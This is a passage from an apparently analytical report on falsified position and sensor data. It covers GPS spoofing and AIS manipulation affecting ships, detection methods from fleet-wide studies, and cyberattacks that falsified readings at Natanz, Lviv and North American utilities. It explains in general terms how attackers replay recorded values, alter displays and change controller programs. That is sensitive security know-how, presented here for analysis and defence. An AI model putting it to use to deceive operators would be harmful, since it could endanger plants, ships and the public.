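"Confirms" is too strong a word for that headline. The companies worked mainly from the same AIS broadcasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements would be. The broadcasts are good evidence that the receiver was giving wrong positions, but they don't explain why the MSC Antonia then ran onto a shoal. A jump of hundreds of miles is hard to miss, and a crew that noticed it could have gone back to radar. Raymaker's explanation, that the jump disoriented the navigators, is plausible, but establishing it would take the ship's voyage recorder or testimony from the bridge. When Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the operator, MSC, had not confirmed spoofing as the cause and nobody had identified the source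 of the spoofing. (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems such as GPS.) In *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026), RNTF states flatly that interference has caused collisions, fires and groundings. For the Antonia, the public evidence supports only the claim that spoofing probably contributed to the grounding.

The evidence is thinner for the Strait of Hormuz. Raymaker wrote in March 2026 that reports indicated GPS spoofing there since the outbreak of the war in Iran, but she gave no ship, date or measurement. FleetLeaks, a website that follows sanctioned vessels, reported in *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026) that the Greek shipowner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through the strait in March with their AIS transponders switched off. A port planner could not have told from the map whether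 a gap in a tanker's track meant that the crew had switched off its transponder or lost its signal.

The interference off Long Beach, California, left much fuller records and was probably not an attack. Between 11 pm and midnight on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port radioed the vessel traffic service to report GPS outages. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) compares the ships' AIS messages with position reports from aircraft and readings from fixed ground stations that monitor satellite signals. All three sources showed anomalies within the same hour, over an area more than 100 miles across. One container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots, and another vessel stopped transmitting AIS for nearly an hour.

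Because ships, aircraft and ground stations all use the same satellites, they would be poor checks on one another's positions, but their simultaneous trouble is good evidence that the fault lay in the signal rather than in one ship's equipment. According to the local harbour safety committee's minutes of 4 February, the Coast Guard had identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley, a former Long Beach harbour pilot, and Goward consider a test at the Point Mugu Sea Range the most likely source, but concede that the data are not conclusive. Visibility was good and all the affected ships reached port safely. The Coast Guard publishes monthly schedules of GPS tests, though many of the mariners may not have known about this one.

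### Ships that broadcast false data about themselves

In September 2023, one old tanker pumped oil into another off southern Greece while both were broadcasting AIS positions more than 6 km away. The Japan Times (2023) described the false coordinates as part of a system for selling sanctioned Russian fuel. They obscure a cargo's origin, which reassures buyers who want to conceal their dealings with Russia. The environmental monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch found other ships carrying Russian oil hundreds of miles from the positions they broadcast. These ships belong to what journalists call the shadow fleet, older tankers with unclear owners.

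On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged oil tanker Pirop broadcast positions near the Bosporus and, at the same time, positions about 800 km away along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case in October, according to FleetLeaks. *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet h.ua, attributes the underlying investigation to Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London. The investigation identified at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea that broadcast unchanging positions while they were hundreds of miles away, six of which showed two positions at once.

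Two positions 800 km apart can't both be true, and anyone with the AIS records can repeat that comparison. The frozen positions were also suspicious because they all dated from 08:13 UTC and their coordinates repeated exactly. A real ship moves a little even at anchor, and its receiver's readings scatter by a few metres. According to Teraz.sk's *Tankery tieňovej flotily údajne falšujú údaje AIS o svojej polohe* (2026), Ollie Ballinger, who tracks the shadow fleet, concluded that the tankers carried identical devices.

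The case for coordination is therefore strong, but the motive is more of an inference. Analysts think the crews were avoiding Ukrainian drone attacks as well as sanctions, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026). Nearly all the tankers had moved to the Russian flag within a year, and most carried nets and metal frames against drones, which fits that explanation. Outlets in Slovakia, Ukraine, South Korea and Italy carried the story within weeks of the Financial Times, but their reports appear to come from the same investigation. An agent that counted them as separate confirmations would be far too confident in the story.

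Some tankers falsify their identities instead of their positions. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) summarises a report, first published in The i Paper, that tankers carrying sanctioned oil drifted close to fishing vessels off the British Isles in 2026 and swapped broadcast identities with them. The practice has spread as tankers avoid the English Channel and sail north of Scotland and west of Ireland, according to a comment on *The imitation game* (2026), a page from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Every position in such a swap can be accurate. A port that compared positions with radar would find a vessel where AIS showed one, and would have to notice that it was far too large to be a fishing vessel.

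### Tracks with no ship behind them

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how data analyst Bjorn Bergman separated real warship tracks from invented ones. He had earlier found sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic whose signals seemed to have been picked up by shore antennas, which normally have a range of about 60 miles. The boats were competitors in simulated races, and the organiser had fed their made-up positions into a public website that collects AIS reports. Such sites pass their data on to commercial services, so subscribers on land saw the boats among the real traffic, although no false radio message reached any ship at sea.

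In February 2021 nine Swedish warships appeared on AIS south of the naval base at Karlskrona, and the Swedish navy confirmed to the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the positions were false. Bergman found a pattern in the technical details of the false messages and searched a worldwide AIS archive for it. The same pattern appeared in parts of the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

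Bergman tested the pattern by comparing reported positions with satellite images taken at the same moment. He had images for suspect stretches of the tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries, and none showed the ship at its reported position. In images from periods when these vessels were sending ordinary AIS messages, the ship was visible every time, so the images were good enough to show a warship. An image from 18 September 2020 shows two fishing boats of 27 and 35 metres but no trace of the 100-metre survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen, which AIS placed nearby. The other vessels on his list remain suspected cases because no image coincided with their tracks.

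The best-known phantom tracks come from the Black Sea in June 2021. AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa for the Russian-controlled base at Sevastopol, 180 miles away, while both were still in Odesa harbour, according to the USNI News report in RNTF's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021). Live webcams showed both ships moored there. On 29 June the American destroyer USS Ross appeared to be sailing five miles off Crimea, but The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reported that a webcam showed it in Odesa and the US Navy confirmed it had not left.

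These tracks could have had serious consequences. Defender did sail past Crimea on 23 June, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS at the time, and Bergman points out that without such a genuine record, a false track could have shown it much closer to shore or behaving aggressively.

Nobody has shown who made the tracks. Land stations received them but satellites did not, and one station in Gdynia seemed to pick up a ship off Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Bergman therefore suspects the tracks came from a simulation program similar to the one behind the sailing races, but he could not establish how its output entered the data. RNTF's editor blamed Russia for the Defender track, but suspected false tracks also put two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*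 leaves open whether the Defender track was mischief or an attempt to prepare evidence of hostile intent.

Other phantom tracks are much cruder. Ukrinform's *Russians spoofed vessel data to create their swastika in Black Sea* reported that a set of them drew a picture in the Black Sea in 2023 at speeds of up to 102 knots, and that British intelligence thought pro-Russian actors had probably made it. The container ship off Long Beach showed almost the same impossible speed. A speed limit would flag both cases as false, but it would not show that only the Long Beach track belonged to a real ship.

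### How crews notice and handle false positions

In 2017 the Black Sea master, who had no second satellite system on board, went back to navigating without satellites. He used radar to measure the direction and distance of points on the coast and plotted them on paper charts. He also switched his electronic chart to dead reckoning, which works out a position from speed and heading, laid the radar picture over it, and kept comparing the two. He reported that the older methods worked well. The Coast Guard published his steps as an example to others in Roper's *Good navigation practices*, and Poseidon Navigation has a fuller version.

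*A Sea of Cyber Threats* (Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 officers from cargo ships, tankers, passenger ships and military vessels. Ten had experienced interference with navigation equipment: false GPS positions, false AIS contacts, jamming, or disturbances whose cause they never learned. One officer said that Iran had attacked his ship and that its apparent position had moved into Iranian waters. Another said that he and his colleagues had to make an effort to convince themselves that AIS contacts near Taiwan were false, because they had used AIS for so long that it had become "a source of truth".

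A crew that notices a wrong position may still be unable to correct it. A third officer's electronic chart showed the ship near Sicily when it was near Cyprus, and nobody could enter the right position in the software by hand. Fourteen of the 21 said their ships had no plan for responding to a cyber-attack beyond, in many cases, calling the IT department. All 21 said their training focused on email and USB sticks. Eight of the ten who had experienced an attack doubted that they could handle one, while nine of the eleven who felt confident or unconcerned had never experienced one.

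Some officers with military training said they could still navigate with a sextant and a paper chart. Several worried that younger colleagues could not, and that ships were losing their paper charts. Raymaker adds in her 2026 article that crews find it hard to tell an attack from a broken receiver, and that they often lack checklists for attacks, though they have them for equipment failures. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Find Training Gaps Impacting Maritime Cybersecurity Readiness*, the researchers recommend ship-specific plans and drills without electronic systems.

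The interviews are better evidence of how crews react to incidents than of what happened. Nobody checked the incidents against tracking data, so the officer who blamed Iran may be right that the position was false but wrong about the source. Eleven of the 21 interviewees were recruited through personal contacts and eight through gCaptain, a website for mariners, which may have attracted people who had experienced interference. Raymaker and colleagues do not claim that the results represent mariners in general, so the ten of 21 who had met interference are not an estimate of its frequency among all officers.

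### How common it is, and what software would have done

These incidents became public because something made them conspicuous: a persistent master, a ship on a shoal, a warship in an unlikely place, or a tanker that sanctions monitors were already following. A receiver that was off by 300 metres for an hour in open water would probably go unreported. Counting reports can also exaggerate the problem, because tests like the one off Long Beach and ordinary faults look like attacks until somebody investigates. Estimating how often positions are falsified takes tracking data from a whole fleet, like that used in the 2026 study of 367,000 ships.

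People read the position reports in all these cases, and they could check them against sources outside the feed, such as a coastline, a webcam or a colleague's answer on the radio. There is no record of how an AI system would have interpreted the same messages. A simple maximum-speed check would have rejected the 100-knot container ship and probably the Antonia's jumps. It would have accepted the tanker with a fishing boat's name, the warships off Karlskrona and the Pirop's frozen position, which looks like that of a ship at anchor.

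An agent built on a language model is harder to predict than a speed-limit check. It might query the jump in position or dismiss it as a typing error, which is often the right explanation in AIS data. Its next action would matter more to the port. It could hold the berth, ask a person, or start emptying a storage tank to make room for diesel from a tanker 800 km away. To find out how an agent would respond, somebody would have to give it the same false track many times, with a true one for comparison, and record what it did.

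## Fleet-wide measurement of GPS spoofing from ship-tracking data

Researchers can search archives of AIS messages for movements that no ship could have made, including in the tracks of ships whose crews noticed nothing wrong.

### Counting ships at airports

C4ADS (2019) made an early large search for GPS spoofing, checking AIS data from January 2013 to November 2018 for ships that reported positions at civilian airports, as ships near Novorossiysk did in 2017. It compared suspect tracks with those of other ships to rule out broken equipment. It found 9,883 instances on 1,311 ships, starting in February 2016. Earlier public reports had put the number of affected ships below 450. The activity came from ten locations in Russia, Crimea and Syria, but Gelendzhik, Sochi and St Petersburg accounted for over 94% of it.

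Each instance is one occasion on which a ship appeared at an airport, so a single ship could account for many. According to C4ADS, the spoofing was probably a defence against drones, because many commercial drones have software that stops them flying near airports. Ships in the area received the same false signal and appeared at airports, where their false positions were easy to find. The search missed any ship whose false position was out at sea. Black Sea ports may also dominate the count partly because so many ships call there.

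### How the Georgia Tech study finds false positions

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech searched worldwide for any impossible ship movement. They used messages from over 367,000 ships, which the company Spire Global collected by satellite and ground station between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

Their software first examines each ship alone. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, keeps a running estimate of the ship's position and velocity. It assumes that the ship holds its speed and heading until the next message, which is reasonable for something as heavy as a cargo ship:

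$$\hat p_{t+\Delta t} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $p_t$ and $v_t$ are the estimated position and velocity, and $\Delta t$ is the time until the next message. When that message arrives, the software measures the distance between the reported and predicted positions, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the report. This is the residual test from the tank example, with the distance as the residual. If more than seven minutes pass without a message, the filter restarts, because its errors grow quickly without new data.

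The software flags a report if it places the ship on land (with a margin of 1 km along the coast), puts it more than 5 km from the predicted position, or implies a speed above 60 knots. Large merchant ships travel below 30 knots, and fast patrol boats reach 35 to 45.

Suppose the tanker heading for the fuel terminal has been making 10 knots, and two of its reports, five minutes apart, lie 12 km apart. A knot is 1.852 km per hour, so the implied speed is

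$$\frac{12\ \text{km}}{5\ \text{min}} = 144\ \text{km/h} \approx 78\ \text{knots}$$

and the software flags the second report. That report also fails the distance check, because the tanker should have moved about 1.5 km and is at least 10 km from where it should be. A jump of 8 km would imply only 52 knots and pass the speed check, but it would still fail the distance check.

The land check catches cases that the speed limit misses. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes about 120 ships that appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, signalling nearly 50 knots without changing location. That speed is below the limit, unlike the 100 knots of the container ship that Haley and Goward describe off Long Beach.

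Isolated bad reports are common. Before any cleaning, 36% of the ships had at least one report more than 5 km from the prediction. Raymaker and colleagues therefore record an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous. The episode ends after two hours without an anomaly.

To compare ships, the software then draws a line for each episode from the ship's last normal position before the episode to its first normal position afterward. Places where the lines of different ships cross suggest a shared cause, and at least five crossings within 50 km form a cluster. Raymaker and colleagues chose 50 km because a ground transmitter can reach a ship's antenna over roughly that distance before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. They drop ships whose episodes never coincide with another ship's, because those episodes are probably self-spoofing or faults. Clusters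 that recur over time count as persistent zones.

### Thirty-one zones

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of those in the data. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. More than half of the affected ships had only one episode, while 8% had twenty or more. Positions on land triggered only 3% of the episodes, which suggests that a search limited to airports would have missed most of them.

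The anomalies formed 31 persistent zones, and Raymaker and colleagues claim strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of them. Thirteen of the 22 combine a distinctive pattern, such as several ships tracing the same circle, with outside reports of spoofing. These 13 are in the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the Strait of Hormuz and the seas of East Asia, and off Gaza. The other nine of the 22 have a distinctive pattern but no outside report. In the remaining nine zones, mostly on Chinese and Russian rivers, ships showed anomalies together but in a less distinctive pattern.

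The Red Sea zone has the most convincing match with a known incident. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier Charmous jumped onto a straight false track near Port Sudan, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. These tracks ran along the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place (about a metre), as the false track of the MSC Antonia before it grounded in May, so the same source was probably active more than three months before the grounding.

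Raymaker and colleagues describe this earlier activity as previously undocumented, which slightly overstates its novelty. Windward counted more than 180 affected ships near Sudan in the first quarter of 2025 and, according to MarineLink, none in the previous quarter. The new finding is the match with the Antonia's track.

The number of ships counted in a zone depends heavily on the 30-minute rule. If a single flagged report is enough to count a ship, the Black Sea total rises from 902 ships to 2,297, and the peak monthly count in the Gulf of Mexico zone rises from 13 to 1,196.

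### SeaSpoofFinder, a simpler search

Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, searched data from a year later with simpler rules and no motion model. They chose a feed with as little filtering as possible because some providers remove implausible positions.

| | Raymaker and colleagues | Winkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | Mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026 |
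| Source of messages | Satellites and ground stations | Shore stations with a range of about 200 km |
| Test for each ship | Land, distance from prediction, speed | Length and speed of the jump since the last report |
| Likely data errors | Left to the 30-minute rule and the comparison of ships | Removes zero coordinates, invalid times, placeholder identities, and jumps almost exactly north-south or east-west |
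| Agreement required | Clusters of crossing lines from several ships | At least two ships that jump from within about 10 km of each other to within about 10 m of each other |
| Areas found | 31 zones worldwide | Baltic, Black Sea, Murmansk, Moscow, Haifa |

The two searches overlap in several areas. Both found ships whose reported positions circled false points in the Black Sea, and ships off Israel whose reported positions moved to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. The searches used data from different suppliers and different winters, so a fault in one feed can't explain the overlap.

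Comparing the two papers also changes the grade of at least one zone. Raymaker and colleagues list five zones in the North Sea and the Baltic as newly identified, including one centred near Kaliningrad. Winkel and colleagues cite earlier reports of spoofing there, including observations from a ship, so that zone does have outside support.

Around Amsterdam, SeaSpoofFinder flagged many events that seemed to recur daily, and some ships briefly appeared to be in Africa. Winkel and colleagues treat these as probable data errors. In one familiar error, a jump "back to port", a ship's position suddenly returns to the harbour it left. If two ships from the same harbour show this error, they satisfy the requirement for agreement between ships. Winkel and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the results.

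### Agreement among ships as a cross-check

One ship's impossible movement is weak evidence of GPS spoofing, because errors in ship-tracking data can produce the same pattern. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, Park, Cho and Son (2026) analysed about 966 million messages from 37,460 ships off South Korea in November and December 2024. They first removed two kinds of error. Ships that share an identity number look like one ship jumping between two places, and old messages that reappear with a new time make a ship seem to move backwards. The reappearing messages affected a third of all the ships.

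Even after this cleaning, 5,242 ships, or one in seven, had reported at least one impossible movement. 76 ships produced 86% of the suspect reports. One of them showed scattered false positions in the same area on all 47 days it reported, while the positions of nearby ships looked normal, which points to a fault on board. When Park and colleagues counted only anomalies that several ships showed together, 134 ships in 48 events remained as possible cases of spoofing.

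Ships have separate receivers, crews and owners, so accidental faults should rarely coincide, let alone take the same form. When the reported positions of a dozen ships jump onto the same line at once, the jumps almost certainly have a common cause. Crew fraud is an unlikely explanation, since the median Georgia Tech zone contained ships from 30 flag states.

Even when many ships' positions go wrong together, the cause may be something other than a false satellite signal. Lloyd's List's *Mass AIS disruption in Baltic linked to amateur Finnish station* reports that an amateur station once transmitted erroneous data that misplaced hundreds or thousands of ships. Kuehne+Nagel's *Fragility of AIS underscored in mass disruption incident* reports that, for about ten minutes, ships from around the world appeared between the island of Bornholm and the Gulf of Finland. The ships had separate receivers,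 but their reports shared a data path. Raymaker and colleagues' 30-minute rule would have excluded an event this short, and Winkel and colleagues' 10 km rule would have excluded ships that jumped from different oceans.

This possibility matters most for the Gulf of Mexico zone. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there seemed to jump thousands of kilometres north-south or east-west at the same time. Raymaker and colleagues take the uniform directions and timing as evidence of spoofing, perhaps from a military test. They also found the event in a public feed from the US agency NOAA. Winkel and colleagues would have discarded such jumps, because an error in one coordinate can produce them.

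The distances also seem too large for a single ground transmitter. The Panama Canal zone also consists of a single day, 31 January, and the Canary Islands zone peaked on 31 December. The month-end dates in all three zones may be a coincidence, but a data-handling fault could also produce them. The NOAA data make an error specific to Spire's feed unlikely, but they don't rule out one in the ships' equipment or the analysis software. Excluding the Gulf and Panama zones would leave 20 of the 22.

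An agent at the port could likewise compare the positions of nearby ships. If one tanker's reported position jumps, the agent can't tell a fault from an attack, but if the positions of six neighbouring ships jump together, it has reason to distrust every satellite position in the area. The absence of jumps doesn't show that the positions are correct, because six ships receiving the same false signal can all report plausible positions.

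### What the searches miss

None of these studies had an independent record of where the ships really were. The security conference reviewers who accepted the Georgia Tech paper noted that it therefore gives no rates for false alarms or missed cases, and Raymaker and colleagues agree that they can't measure these rates. South Korea's military announced GPS jamming in the area during Park and colleagues' study period, but didn't give the times and places needed to check individual events.

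Raymaker and colleagues used indirect checks instead. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, their software flagged less than 1% of ships. In Rotterdam it flagged 28 out of 13,073. That suggests few false alarms in ordinary traffic, but does not show how much spoofing the software missed. When they varied the thresholds, all 31 zones remained at every distance limit from 2 to 10 km, but only 17 remained when 90% of reports in a window had to be anomalous. These trials take the original 31 zones as the standard, so they measure how stable the result is.

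Requiring agreement among ships excludes deception by a single ship. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) traces one tanker through about half an hour of outside interference in July 2025 and then six weeks of probable self-spoofing along the north coast of South America that autumn. Such a search could find the outside interference but would discard the probable self-spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues looked for cases like this separately by comparing isolated anomalies with sanctions lists, and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably falsified their own positions.

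Small displacements also escape detection. Raymaker and colleagues set the limit at 5 km to avoid flagging ordinary errors of up to a few hundred metres, but an error much smaller than 5 km could put a tanker outside a dredged channel. Park and colleagues found two neighbouring ships whose positions repeatedly jumped by about 200 metres over five and a half hours. They could detect the jumps because the reports came about a second apart, so even a short jump implied an impossible speed.

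Gradual changes are even harder to find. The Kalman filter keeps adjusting to what a ship reports, so a false track that moves smoothly soon looks normal, just as the frozen gauge did when each prediction started from the last false reading. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss interference that stays within plausible movement, and call their figures a lower bound. The figures are a lower bound only if nearly all the zones they found are real.

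C4ADS describes a 2013 experiment in which University of Texas at Austin researchers fed false positions to a superyacht's navigation system. The captain made slight corrections to stay on course, but these took the yacht several degrees off course, and no alarm sounded.

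## Case reports of manipulated readings in industrial plants

Plant operators depend on their instruments as the superyacht's captain did, and in a handful of public cases somebody falsified what the instruments showed. An attacker can alter a measurement, so that the controller and everyone above it receive a wrong value. The attacker can also alter only the display, or leave the readings alone and change the commands that reach the equipment. News reports often don't distinguish between these three attacks, although each would mislead an agent differently. The table shows each attack at tank 4 of the imaginary fuel terminal, and adds the case in which the data stops.

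| What changes | At tank 4 | Who is misled | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The gauge sends 9 metres when the level is 11 | The controller, the operators and any agent | Natanz, Lviv |
| Display | The controller has 11 metres but the screen shows 9 | The operators and any agent that reads the screen | US campaign, 2026 |
| Command or control program | Every reading shows 11 metres but the inlet valve stays open | Anyone who assumes that the order to close it took effect | Natanz, US campaign |
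| Loss of view | The screen goes blank | Nobody, if people notice the gap | Lviv, US water utilities, July 2026 |

### Recorded readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's gas centrifuges had rotors that spun very fast in a near vacuum and could break if the gas pressure or the speed was wrong. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a control-system security consultant, worked out what the malware did from its code and from photographs and film of the plant, and found two separate attacks.

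The earlier attack targeted the plant's protection system, which shuts valves around a failing centrifuge and releases excess gas through exhaust valves. The malware ran on the controllers, where it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave. The control-room screens, any alarm software and the plant's own control program all received the recorded values. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.

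The attackers also had to keep small separate controllers from opening the exhaust valves when the pressure rose. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers registered any pressure as normal. Sensors on the pipes leading in and out would have shown the blockage and triggered an alarm, so the attackers had to falsify their readings as well. Liu and colleagues had proved for power grids that false readings escape detection when they agree with one another, and the attackers at Natanz took great trouble to make theirs agree.

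The later attack, from 2009, drove the rotors about a third too fast for 15 minutes. In another run it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. Langner found that only the pressure attack used the recording, although many accounts of Stuxnet say that the recording also hid these speed changes. The speed attack suspended the normal control program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. Any screen that read this memory would have shown the last speeds from before the attack, which would have looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. Langner could not establish whether the plant's operators had such a screen.

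The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet in 2010, but not because of the false readings. Somebody had uploaded an early version to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version was much more conspicuous because it spread by itself between Windows computers. It still contained the code for the pressure attack, although it no longer ran it, and Langner thinks the attack might otherwise never have come to light.

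The staff had other clues. Langner notes that they could have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The speed attack also left the protection system working, so its screens would have shown broken centrifuges as isolated. But Iran's centrifuges broke so often that isolated ones looked ordinary, much as wrong destination codes do at Rotterdam.

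Langner's evidence for what the code was built to do is strong, since other analysts can examine the same code, but his evidence for the damage it caused is much weaker. He had no information on how many controllers the malware infected, and he concedes that something else could have caused the trouble at Natanz described in the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2009 reports. He infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early rather than to destroy hundreds at once, which would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

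### Cold water reported as hot in Lviv

On the night of 22 January 2024, heating failed in sub-zero temperatures in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. The industrial security company Dragos published the main account, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), with details from Ukraine's security service. The attackers may have entered the heating company's network nine months earlier through a router. The network did not adequately separate the router from the heating controllers, so the attackers could send commands directly to the controllers.

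According to SecurityWeek, which cites Dragos, the controllers then reported that the water was hot when it was cold. The system stopped heating it and pumped cold water to the buildings. The controllers responded correctly to a false temperature, as the controller on tank 4 does to a false level.

The attackers used a command to produce the false measurement. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that they changed parameters in the controllers, which made the controllers report incorrectly. They also replaced the controllers' built-in software with an older version that lacked monitoring, so the operators lost their view of the process. Graham and colleagues say the attackers did not try to destroy the controllers.

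Accounts disagree on how many homes lost heat and for how long. Graham and colleagues give more than 600 apartment buildings and almost two days of repairs. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes the security service as saying "more than 600 households", with service quickly restored. UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024), written on the day of the outage, cites the city council's count of 324 heating points that stopped after a failure at 02:00. Staff had restarted 175 of them by 09:30. "Buildings" is probably right, because 600 households would mean fewer than two for each heating point, which is implausible for a district of apartment blocks.

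Most residents probably lost heat for less than the reported figure of almost two days, which fits the whole repair better. The city's mayor announced that heating was back when only 30% of the hot water had been restored, according to UNN's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*. He described a malfunction with suspected outside interference, which the authorities were still checking. UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored* reports that both services were back in almost all the buildings by morning.

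The role of the controllers is more sharply disputed. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, from a company that sells network protection for plants, compares the Dragos account with a response from SCADASEC, a discussion group for industrial security. SCADASEC objects that controllers of this make mainly read heat meters, and that nobody has clearly shown they controlled the heating. It also challenges the evidence for the malware's role. Dragos had found FrostyGoop separately, in April 2024, with a file containing the internet address of one such controller, which SCADASEC traced to Romania.

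If the controllers only read meters, a false temperature would not by itself have stopped the heat. The outage stopped 324 heating points, and the security service confirmed an attack, but the claim that false measurements caused the outage rests on what Ukrainian investigators told one company. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats this claim, as do MITRE and the press, but the repetition adds little independent support. Unit 42 also did not confirm how the attackers got in. The many reports on the tanker Pirop likewise came from one investigation.

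### Three incidents in Canada

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025), an alert of 29 October, reports three incidents in one sentence each. At a water facility, someone tampered with "water pressure values", and service to the community got worse. At an oil and gas company, someone manipulated an automated tank gauge, which set off false alarms. At a farm, someone manipulated the temperature and humidity levels of a grain-drying silo, which the Centre says could have become unsafe if nobody had caught it in time.

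The source is authoritative, since the Centre and the federal police received the reports directly, but one sentence is too little to classify an incident. A pressure "value" could be a reading or the set point, the pressure the pumps are meant to maintain, and the silo's "levels" are ambiguous in the same way. TechRadar's *Canadian government claims hacktivists are attacking water and energy facilities* changes the pressure values to pressure "valves", which makes the incident a clear case of altered commands. The alert does not support that interpretation, and an agent that took the news story as a second source would have learned something false.

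The tank gauge case is the clearest of the three and the most relevant to the port, because the operators received false alarms. The alert doesn't say how anyone found out that the alarms were false, or whether the company stopped work because of them. According to the alert, the incidents were possible because the equipment was reachable from the internet. The Centre thinks that hacktivists, who attack for publicity or a political cause, often choose such targets because they are easy to reach.

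### Altered screens and alarms in the United States

The best official evidence of altered displays comes from the 2026 campaign against controllers in US water, energy and government facilities. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in April and updated in July, seven US agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran and date the disruption from at least March.

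The advisory states that the attackers altered data on the screens of operators and supervisory systems, which the operators relied on. It names neither the values nor the facilities, so outsiders cannot judge whether a screen showed a slightly wrong pressure or an absurd one. The agencies learned of the disruption by working with the victims, but the advisory does not explain how any victim first noticed the false data. It reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

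The attackers also changed the programs that the controllers run, which may matter more. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could reach an unsafe state without warning to the operators. At one victim, the altered program kept its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that kept the plant within safe limits, so the plant could appear to run normally until those limits were needed.

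A similar campaign in November 2023 was much easier to notice because, according to the FBI, the attackers left an image on the screens announcing the hack. They called themselves CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and compromised at least 75 devices. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, attributes a campaign in the US and the UK to the same group and describes a shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The agencies are more cautious about who was responsible, calling the 2023 attacks similar and the 2026 attackers Iranian-affiliated. They also do not describe a shift in tactics, and they record that the 2023 attackers had already replaced controller programs with malicious ones. Both accounts identify the same weakness, controllers that anyone could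 reach from the internet.

A wave of attacks on water utilities from 27 July 2026 is easy to confuse with this campaign. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), written with the Environmental Protection Agency, covers incidents in at least seven states. The attackers changed controllers' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not run it. Victims reported lost pressure and flooding. CISA says some utilities issued boil-water notices and ran their plants by hand for a sustained period. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July.

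This wave of attacks mostly took data away rather than falsifying it. It resembles jamming, which a crew notices, while the altered displays resemble spoofing. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that investigators had not publicly attributed the wave to anyone, so the attribution to Iran should not be applied to it. According to the FBI's notice, at least one organisation found altered controller programs after noticing that the programs differed between several of its sites. Comparing sites can reveal such changes unless the attackers have made the same change everywhere.

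### If an agent had read the screens

None of these accounts mentions an AI agent, so everything in this part is inference from the reported facts.

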